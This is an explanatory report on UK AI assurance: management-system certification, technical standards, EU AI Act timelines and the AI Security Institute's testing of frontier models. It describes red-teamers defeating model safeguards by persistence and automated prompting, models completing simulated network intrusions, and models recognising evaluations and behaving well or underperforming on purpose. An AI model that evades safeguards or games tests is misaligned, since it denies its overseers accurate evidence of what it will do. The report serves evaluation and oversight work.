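Suppose the supplier gets its certificate in January and in March replaces the language model inside the tool with a cheaper one. It may not have to tell the certification body. The examples of changes that a supplier must report include changes to owners, staff and processes, but not to AI models. If its procedures stay the same, the supplier could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

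Its procedure for changes requires a test on 200 past attendances, and the new model must detect at least 90% of the emergencies among them. The 200 attendances include 20 emergencies, and the model detects 18. The engineer records the result, the responsible manager signs it, and the new version goes out to hospitals.

But 20 cases are too few. If the new model really detects only 80% of emergencies, its chance of catching at least 18 out of 20 is

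$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{20-k}\approx 21\%.$$

A model that misses one emergency in five therefore has about a one-in-five chance of passing. By the time the auditor returns, hospitals will have used the new model for perhaps ten months, and the records will show that the supplier followed its procedure. A good auditor might ask why the test was so small, which the standard allows because auditors have to judge whether the management system is effective. A less confident auditor would accept the records without asking.

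*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, published by the AIQI Consortium, which works with UKAS, acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully covers whether a system maintains its performance when a developer retrains the model or changes the underlying technology.

A company can keep its management-system certificate while the models available through its certified services change. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that it had an accredited certificate covering four AI services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several companies. Over the next year, AWS added many new models to Bedrock, including Anthropic's Claude 4. Auditors returned a year after the announcement and had no findings. Their result is evidence that AWS manages its services in an orderly way, but not that each new model was safe for everything customers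 did with it.

Under the rules, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and the supplier cannot put the certification mark on its packaging. Still, a hospital manager who reads "ISO 42001 certified" on the supplier's website could easily mistake this for certification of the tool itself.

### UKAS accreditation and use of the certificate

UKAS first asked certification bodies to express interest by 31 March 2024 (UKAS). It then ran a pilot, and its assessors watched audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven bodies were close to finishing and another 12 were applying.

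BSI received the first accreditation, which it announced on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025), nearly two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported a second body's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. At least three certification bodies are therefore accredited, and probably more, because four more were close to finishing in September 2025. UKAS has since ended the pilot and handles new applications as part of its normal work.

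Companies could get accredited certificates without waiting for UKAS. AWS had one a year before UKAS accredited anyone, so a body in another country must have accredited the certifier. BSI also holds Dutch accreditation. British companies can use certificates accredited abroad too, but the British system was slower than its competitors.

UKAS has also started to accredit organisations that certify individuals' competence in AI assurance. It accredited the first, PECB, on 18 August 2026 to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). This fits the government's decision to start by building a profession, which it made partly because there were so few standards for accrediting firms.

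Few companies hold the certificate so far. ISO keeps no official count, and the estimates come from businesses that sell training or software for the standard. NovelVista cites a figure of about 350 certified organisations worldwide in mid-2026, while ISMS.online put the number at under 500 early in the year. These estimates are rough, but BSI (2026) also said in April that only a small number had been certified. By comparison, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, although that standard has been available since 2005.

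More firms are interested in ISO/IEC 42001 than are certified to it. In a poll that BSI reported when it announced its accreditation, 26% of firms said they were taking steps to align with the standard. A company can align with it without an audit and may get much of the benefit, but its customers would have to rely on the company's own claim.

### Standards that look at the product

Other standards address a hospital's question more directly. One is BS 30440, a standard for healthcare AI that BSI published in 2023. It covers a product from the first idea to monitoring in use, and requires evidence that the product benefits patients, performs well, fits safely into clinical work and treats different groups fairly. An assessor using it would have to examine how well the triage tool detects emergencies. If the supplier changed the model, the old evidence would no longer describe the product.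 BS 30440 is voluntary, and meeting it does not replace the approval that medical device law may require.

ISO/IEC TR 24027 is narrower and describes ways to measure bias, which often give different answers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A recruitment tool shortlists 40 men and 24 women, all of them qualified. It has found 80% of the qualified candidates in each group, so it is unbiased by one common measure. By another, which compares the share of all applicants shortlisted from each group, it favours men by 40% to 24%.

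The document explains such measures but sets no pass mark, because it is a technical report and gives information rather than requirements. A certifier would first have to decide which measure to use and how large a gap to allow. The choice depends on the law and on what the tool is for. ISO/IEC 42006 lists the report among the documents that audit teams should know, which should help them notice when a supplier has picked the measure that makes its product look best.

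The third example concerns security. In January 2025 the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) set out voluntary measures against threats such as data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model's training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the model reads. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223.

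ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old data and models and include testing, security updates and monitoring. A companion document explains how to assess a system against them. Under the British code, developers should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. The triage tool's supplier needed to retest detection rates in the same way, but security tests don't measure whether a tool mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

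### How long a standard takes to write

National standards bodies write international standards through committees of experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the result. BSI represents the UK. A committee agrees on a proposal, drafts the standard and works through comments from each country. To pass, a draft usually needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The process commonly takes about three years. At the pace METR measured, the best models' time horizon would double ten times in that period, a thousandfold rise.

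ISO/IEC 42006, a supporting standard, was due in February 2025, but ISO (2025) did not publish it until July, more than a year after UKAS had started preparing to accredit auditors.

The security standard was developed much faster. ETSI completed a first specification in April 2025, less than three months after the British code appeared, and adopted the European standard on 8 December. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes the steps in between, which included consultation and ballots through national bodies such as BSI. Those bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

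The UK's code took about nineteen months to become a European standard, counting from the start of consultation in May 2024. This is a fairer figure than the ten months from code to standard, because the UK had done much of the work beforehand. Other governments could copy its method, which was to write a short text, consult on it widely and hand it to a standards body nearly finished. The method works best where experts already agree, and they largely agreed on the basics of AI security but agree much less about how to test an AI agent.

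The British code will now change to match the standard that was based on it, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

### Slow ageing or paperwork?

Standards take a long time to write, so it is useful if they stay applicable for a long time. ISO/IEC 42001 was published before companies used AI agents widely, but its requirement to assess a system's effects applies to agents as well as chatbots. Tests go out of date much sooner, as METR found with its own tasks.

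Good management also makes tests more useful, because someone has to plan them, keep the results and act on them. When police chiefs went back to the more biased facial recognition setting, a working management system would at least have recorded who made the decision and why, and an outside auditor could have asked about it a year before the public found out.

Critics can reply that such a standard certifies paperwork. One purpose of the second stage is to confirm that a company follows its own policies, and undemanding policies are easier to follow. The AIQI Consortium thinks that a new company could seek certification before it is fully operational, as long as it has procedures and can show evidence of them. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to check that the system works, because nobody can tell whether a complaints procedure, for example, works before the company has customers.

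The critics are right about what the certificate leaves out, but a hospital should still use it as a first filter, because a supplier that can't say who approves its updates is a poor choice even if its latest test results are excellent. The hospital should also check that the certificate covers the team that makes the tool, and ask for test results from the exact version on sale. The contract should require the supplier to repeat the tests, on enough cases, whenever it changes the model. A supplier with a good management system could do this cheaply because it would already have most of the records.

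It is too early to know whether certified companies cause fewer AI accidents, because only a few hundred certificates exist worldwide and most are recent.

### EU standards and British exporters

British companies that sell AI in the European Union have to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including recruitment tools. Their makers have to manage risks, control data quality and make human oversight possible.

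The EU has postponed these duties. Its Council gave final approval to changes to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 August 2026 for the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, which the EU did not postpone
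- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned
- August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules

Late standards were a large part of the reason. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard written for the Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission asked for these standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. Without them, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law's general wording meant for their products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

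An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not be enough for a British exporter to comply with the EU AI Act. The AIQI Consortium explains that the standard deals with how an organisation works, while the Act deals with individual AI systems. This is more convincing than ISMS.online's view that the standard is the leading candidate for official use under the Act. European committees have also been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act.

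Suppose a company in Manchester sells its recruitment tool to employers in Leeds and Munich. For the German customers, it will need technical documents, test evidence and a conformity assessment, which makers of recruitment tools can carry out themselves. Building a second version with weaker checks for Leeds would be wasteful, so British job applicants may get protections that Parliament never required. The company's British customers may also pay for some of the extra work. BSI remains a member of the European standards bodies, which lets British experts try to influence the details of the standards, but the UK no longer has a vote on EU law.

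The delay gives this company until December 2027 to prepare. Waiting for every standard would be risky, because the Act's duties apply whether or not the committees finish in time. The company can start with work that any version of the standards is likely to require, such as recording where its training data came from and testing whether the tool treats men and women differently.

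## The AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models

AISI staff test frontier models, often before the public can use them, for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster. By contrast, an auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 without running its AI product. AISI issues no certificates, and it has no legal power to demand a model, order a developer to fix one or stop a release.

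### Origin, remit and staff

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street and told him that AI's abilities were growing ever faster. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The government set up a £100 million taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. Several developers promised there to let governments test their models, and the institute has relied on such promises ever since.

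AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's behaviour. It also studies alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the goals people intend. It doesn't check whether a model gives sound medical advice or treats job applicants fairly, so a hospital can't use AISI's tests of the underlying model to judge how well its triage tool works.

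In May 2026 AISI had about 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but many employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty". AISI needs people who know how the companies work, but a tester who hopes to join a company such as OpenAI might be less strict when testing its models. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI to address his own conflict of interest.

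When AISI launched, the government promised it priority access to a new £300 million network of public supercomputers. These are useful for research and for testing open-weight models, which anyone can download. Closed models normally stay on the developer's servers, so AISI depends on the company for both permission and computing power to test them.

### £80 million against £2 trillion

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wants developers to open their models to independent testers before release. On 5 December 2026 she said that AISI's funding equals 0.004% of world spending on AI (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). AiSeek's *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (2026) puts AISI's funding at £80 million a year and world spending at more than £2 trillion.

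The comparison is a poor guide to how much money AISI needs. Much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one. AISI's £80 million is about £800,000 per employee, more than five times the pay cap, so most of it must go on things other than salaries, presumably computing, contractors and research grants. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, less than a tenth of AISI's funding. AISI probably lacks specialists and secure access to models more than it lacks money.

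HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised AISI an additional £120 million. Five weeks later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that the Budget had set aside a further £500 million to test frontier models, build cyber defences that use AI, and keep schools, hospitals and councils safe. The £120 million is probably part of that sum, in which case AISI would get 24% of it.

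The Treasury also listed £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Together with AISI's £120 million, these items total £415 million, so the £500 million either includes something else or counts the items differently. The Treasury did not say how many years AISI's money has to last. Spending it in one year would raise AISI's budget to two and a half times its present size, while spreading it over four would add £30 million a year, an increase of more than a third.

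### How AISI tests a model

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions with known answers. For example, testers might describe a failed laboratory experiment and ask the model what went wrong. Software can put hundreds of these questions to a model and mark the answers within hours. However, a model that can explain how to do a task may not be able to do it, and a person who reads the explanation may not be able to either.

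Agent tasks are closer to real use because the model receives a goal and some tools, such as a command line on a sealed-off computer, and has to work through many steps by itself. In cybersecurity, many of these tasks follow a format called capture the flag, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. gentic.news reports that on AISI's expert-level set, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The 2.8-point gap between the first two means little, since a score of 70% on a set of 100 tasks would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The 19-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is much less likely to be due to chance.

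Scores like these become useful when testers compare them with what people can do. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in May that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. For biological weapons, it is fairer to compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only a search engine, because a novice who gets good answers still has to do the laboratory work. Tests of manipulation also require human participants. A study AISI published in 2025, in which chatbots changed people's political opinions, involved nearly 77,000 people.

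Expert red-teaming tests a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of what gets through. AISI's red team, led by the computer scientist Xander Davies, tries to get past these safeguards. In spring 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A chatbot that The New York Times agreed not to name first refused to help make a biological weapon, then complied after thousands of automated prompts.

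Persistence matters because a safeguard that usually works can still fail somebody who keeps trying. OpenAI says that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1-0.915^{10}\approx 59\%$$

for Astra and more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also watches accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky, which ought to catch some people before their tenth try. The improvement is real, but Astra's refusal rate sounds more reassuring than it is.

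AISI runs many of its automated tests with Inspect, software it wrote and has offered for free since 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, a method for attempting them (such as answering directly or using tools repeatedly) and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect then sends the tasks to the chosen model, can run the model's code in a sealed environment, and records each step so that someone can later check why the model passed or failed. To test a new model, AISI can rerun the same tasks and change little more than the model's name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, including in the United States. If two of them get different results for the same model, they can compare their code and records to find out why, although sharing software doesn't improve badly chosen tasks.

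### Four days in November

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the tests ending, and AISI published its results on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch. AISI was quicker in April, when it published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

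Four days is enough for a test that software can run and mark. In that time AISI completed 12 attempts with a median length of 15.4 hours, so it must have run several at once. It can't shorten a study of human volunteers this way, because people take weeks or months to learn laboratory skills. Short testing periods therefore favour cybersecurity tests, where software can check whether an attack worked, over biology tests, where the worst outcome might be more harmful.

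Developers also don't tell AISI's researchers how they train and build their best models. AISI keeps much of its own research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Publishing a way round a safeguard would help criminals until the developer fixed it, and published test questions could end up in the training data of the next model, which would then score well from memory. But this secrecy also means that MPs, buyers and sector regulators often can't judge how serious a weakness was or find out whether anyone repaired it.

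### The cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated company network with computers, accounts and security controls. Testers can watch a model attempt an attack on it without harming anyone. Ranges are harder than capture-the-flag tasks because the model has to link many steps and recover from its mistakes.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Its 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten. It also reports that this version was the first to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

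Sources disagree about whether GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two or three of its ten attempts, but the difference hardly matters with so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and even the rise from three successes to six could be chance. The important change is that models now sometimes complete The Last Ones, which earlier models never did.

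AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies.

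The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of OpenAI's new models got through it without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

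The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly says that the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The missing safeguards are the least troubling of these omissions, because AISI wanted to know what the model can do, and anyone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards would have the same abilities. The missing defenders matter more. An alert security team would have time to notice and respond to an attack that lasts 15 hours, though many small companies have nobody on duty at night.

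Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, is a useful check on AISI's result. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in two of Irregular's groups of tasks, but not against "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may have set different standards, since a network can follow many good practices without following all of them.

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said that its results supported the rating. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Results from one simulated network can't establish that a model meets the first criterion, but they are decent evidence that it meets the second, with some doubt about how hardened the target was. A cautious developer would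 apply the stricter safeguards anyway, because wrongly treating a model as dangerous does much less harm than wrongly treating it as safe.

### How a test wears out

AISI had some warning that its ranges might not stay difficult for long. *AI cyber threats*, a letter from two ministers to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), reports that AISI estimated in April that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight months. Over the five months that Zero Energy took to make, capability would grow about 1.5-fold at the old rate and 2.4-fold at the new one. The models tested on a new range are therefore well ahead of those its designers had access to. The difficulty is in building the tests, since running this one took only days.

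The Zero Energy range still has some uses. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so success rates can no longer separate them, but GPT-6.2 Astra took only about 36% as long as the other and cost about 39% as much. AISI could add defenders to the range or correct the setup error, and it could keep testing cheaper open-weight models on it. When one of those models succeeds, nobody will be able to withdraw it, so the date of that success will matter a good deal to British companies. But the range can't measure how much more the next frontier model can break into than GPT-6.2 Astra.

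AI agents might help AISI build new ranges faster, but someone would have to check those ranges for errors. The mistake in Zero Energy's setup suggests that checking is hard even when human experts have spent five months on the work.

### What happened to the findings on Mythos and Fable 5

Ministers and officials can respond quickly to AISI's findings. In April, AISI found Claude Mythos Preview substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. By 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced the model, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, were urging companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reports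 in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

All of this was advice to the possible victims. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public in April, but that was the company's own decision.

AISI tested two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, published by Westminster Brief, one peer said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had released the technology "regardless". Another peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. If so, a user who got past Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos, the more dangerous model.

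The first peer wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models and said that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. The minister also repeated that sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks in their own fields. That does not answer the objection, because no sector regulator is responsible for whether a general-purpose model gives instructions for making a poison.

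The minister did not answer yes or no when asked whether Anthropic was fixing the weakness, and spoke instead of AISI's "great relationships" with developers and the findings it publishes. Anthropic did not take part in the debate. One peer thought the company had seemed reluctant when someone first raised the problem, but that is weak evidence of what it did afterwards. Davies has said that developers usually try to fix what the red team finds and then report back.

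The minister said that by the day of the debate both models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. According to one peer, the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Another peer attributed the order to security flaws. Britain had tested the models in advance but could not stop their release.

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a ban on releasing models with any weakness would keep all of them off the market. A known weakness therefore isn't enough to show that Anthropic should have withheld its model. The danger depends on how much skill and time an attacker needs and what they would gain. A gap that takes a team of specialists six hours to find is less dangerous than one a teenager could find in ten minutes, unless the specialists' method spreads online. Outsiders need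 these details to judge the June release properly, but AISI does not publish most of them.

AISI also has to stay on good terms with the companies it criticises. A developer that disliked its findings could send the next model late or not at all. AISI has already lost access once, for a different reason. In September the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI, and access took 17 days to restore. AISI does not depend on fees from developers, which makes it more independent than most assurance firms, but a private assessor can make access a term of its contract.

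### Does a passed test show that a model is safe?

A developer can truthfully advertise that AISI has tested its model, even if AISI found serious faults. A clean result would mean more, but less than many buyers might assume. It would show that one group of testers did not get the model to do anything dangerous in the time they had.

Part of the problem is the small number of attempts. If a model fails all of ten attempts at a range, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Even a 10% rate might be enough for a criminal, because software can keep trying until somebody notices and blocks it. One success would take ten attempts on average, which would cost about $1,700 at $168 an attempt, the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

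A model can also become more capable after the test. Users may give it better tools or instructions, and the developer may release an improved version under a similar name. The later Mythos Preview passed an industrial range that no earlier model had.

The most awkward possibility is that a model recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought it was being tested. AISI is studying whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them. A model that recognises a test might refuse a dangerous request that it would accept from a customer, or deliberately do badly when its abilities are being measured.

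Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let $\pi$ be the chance, before any test, that a model would behave dangerously in real use, and $d$ the chance that the test exposes such a model. Assume that a safe model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}.$$

If $\pi = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$, a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognises the test 60% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes it only 36% of the time. A pass then looks the same to the testers but lowers the probability only to just under 7%.

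This problem matters much less when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra may have recognised Zero Energy as a simulation, but it could not have broken in 12 times out of 12 without the ability to do so. AISI's tests are therefore better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at giving developers proof that it won't.

Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, and compare how a model behaves when they tell it that it is being tested and when they don't. They can also look for signs that the model recognises a test, either in the reasoning it writes before it answers or in its internal activity. Both of these checks need deeper access than asking questions and reading replies. Testers would also want to know whether the developer had trained the model on similar tests, because this could teach it what a test looks like, but AISI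 does not receive this kind of information.

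## Seventeen days without early access to American models

AISI needs a developer's consent to test a closed model before release, and in autumn 2026 it turned out to need the US government's consent as well. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed this. The seventeen days are the gap between those two articles. Nobody has published when the request began or ended, and AISI had missed one model before the first article appeared.

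### American controls before September

The US government had been tightening its control over new models since June, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called developers' participation voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). But the administration then barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Two weeks later the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

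The restrictions on Fable 5 prompted the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to warn in July about Britain's dependence on foreign models. That dependence puts services at risk as well as testing. If a supplier had moved its triage tool to Fable 5 in the week of the launch, hospitals would have lost the tool, however well it had done in tests, when Anthropic took the model offline.

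The administration met technology companies on 4 August to finalise its review process, which covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. Outsiders therefore could not check how long a review should take or when an allied government could see a model.

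### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AWS (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1, which kept its full cyber and biology capabilities, went only to approved users.

About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing, although it had given it to similar American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time an Anthropic model had launched without AISI's pre-release tests. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government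 to extend access to international partners. This suggests that the US government had a say in who got access, but it doesn't show whether the government or Anthropic decided to leave AISI out.

The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Neither reply explained what had happened with Mythos 5.1.

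The Politico article followed on 24 September. It relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The American official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anonymous sources in both governments are good evidence that the request existed, but its exact terms remain uncertain. The American official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, American agencies must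 either have finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra in time for AISI to test it or have made an exception.

The *Telegraph* credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind ever stopped sharing. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

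On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models", after work with developers and the US government. It did not name the models or say whether they were already on sale. In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI launched it, which is better evidence that early access had resumed, at least with OpenAI.

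### Which models did AISI miss?

| Model | Launch in September 2026 | Did AISI test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, for approved US organisations | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September, on general sale | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |

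Mythos 5.1 is the only confirmed case. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to it. The launches of 22 September came two days before the Politico article, so the White House's request may have covered them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company confirmed it.

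The gap lasted at least 40 days for Mythos 5.1, from its launch to the reported reversal. At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best models would grow by about 11% in 17 days and 29% in 40 days. AISI's general knowledge of AI would hardly go out of date in that time. The problem was the number of launches. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least six models in September alone, and AISI has only one chance to test each model before its release.

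### Promises and memoranda

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had no legal remedy when it lost access, because it relies on voluntary promises and on memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do and usually can't be enforced in court. AISI lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind among its featured work. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, Parliament would have to legislate to give AISI the power to compel developers.

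The American testing body also works through agreements of this kind. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the body's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, rest on updated memoranda. But the US government can also stop exports, as it did in June. By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) described an administration that dictated which companies could use new models. A developer might lose its foreign customers by ignoring a request from the White House, while ignoring one from AISI risks some bad publicity in Britain.

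Narayan's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), unintentionally illustrates AISI's weakness. Narayan argued that laws need experts to enforce them, recalling that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate of four in 1833. Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no comparable right of access.

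The American case for going first has some force. If a model can find serious flaws in government networks, it makes sense to fix them before many people can use the model. But this is a better reason to delay foreign customers than to delay a small team of testers in an allied government. AISI's access should also add little to the risk of a hostile country stealing a model, because closed models normally stay on the developer's servers during testing. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that AI companies could not prevent such a theft themselves.

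AISI could also have no time to test a model before launch if it must wait for American agencies to finish their review. If those agencies use all 30 days and the developer launches the next morning, AISI gets the model at the same time as the public. The two governments could avoid this by letting AISI start in the last week of the American review, which would not delay the launch. A week should be long enough for AISI's hardest cyber test, which took four days in November, but it would be too short for studies with human volunteers.

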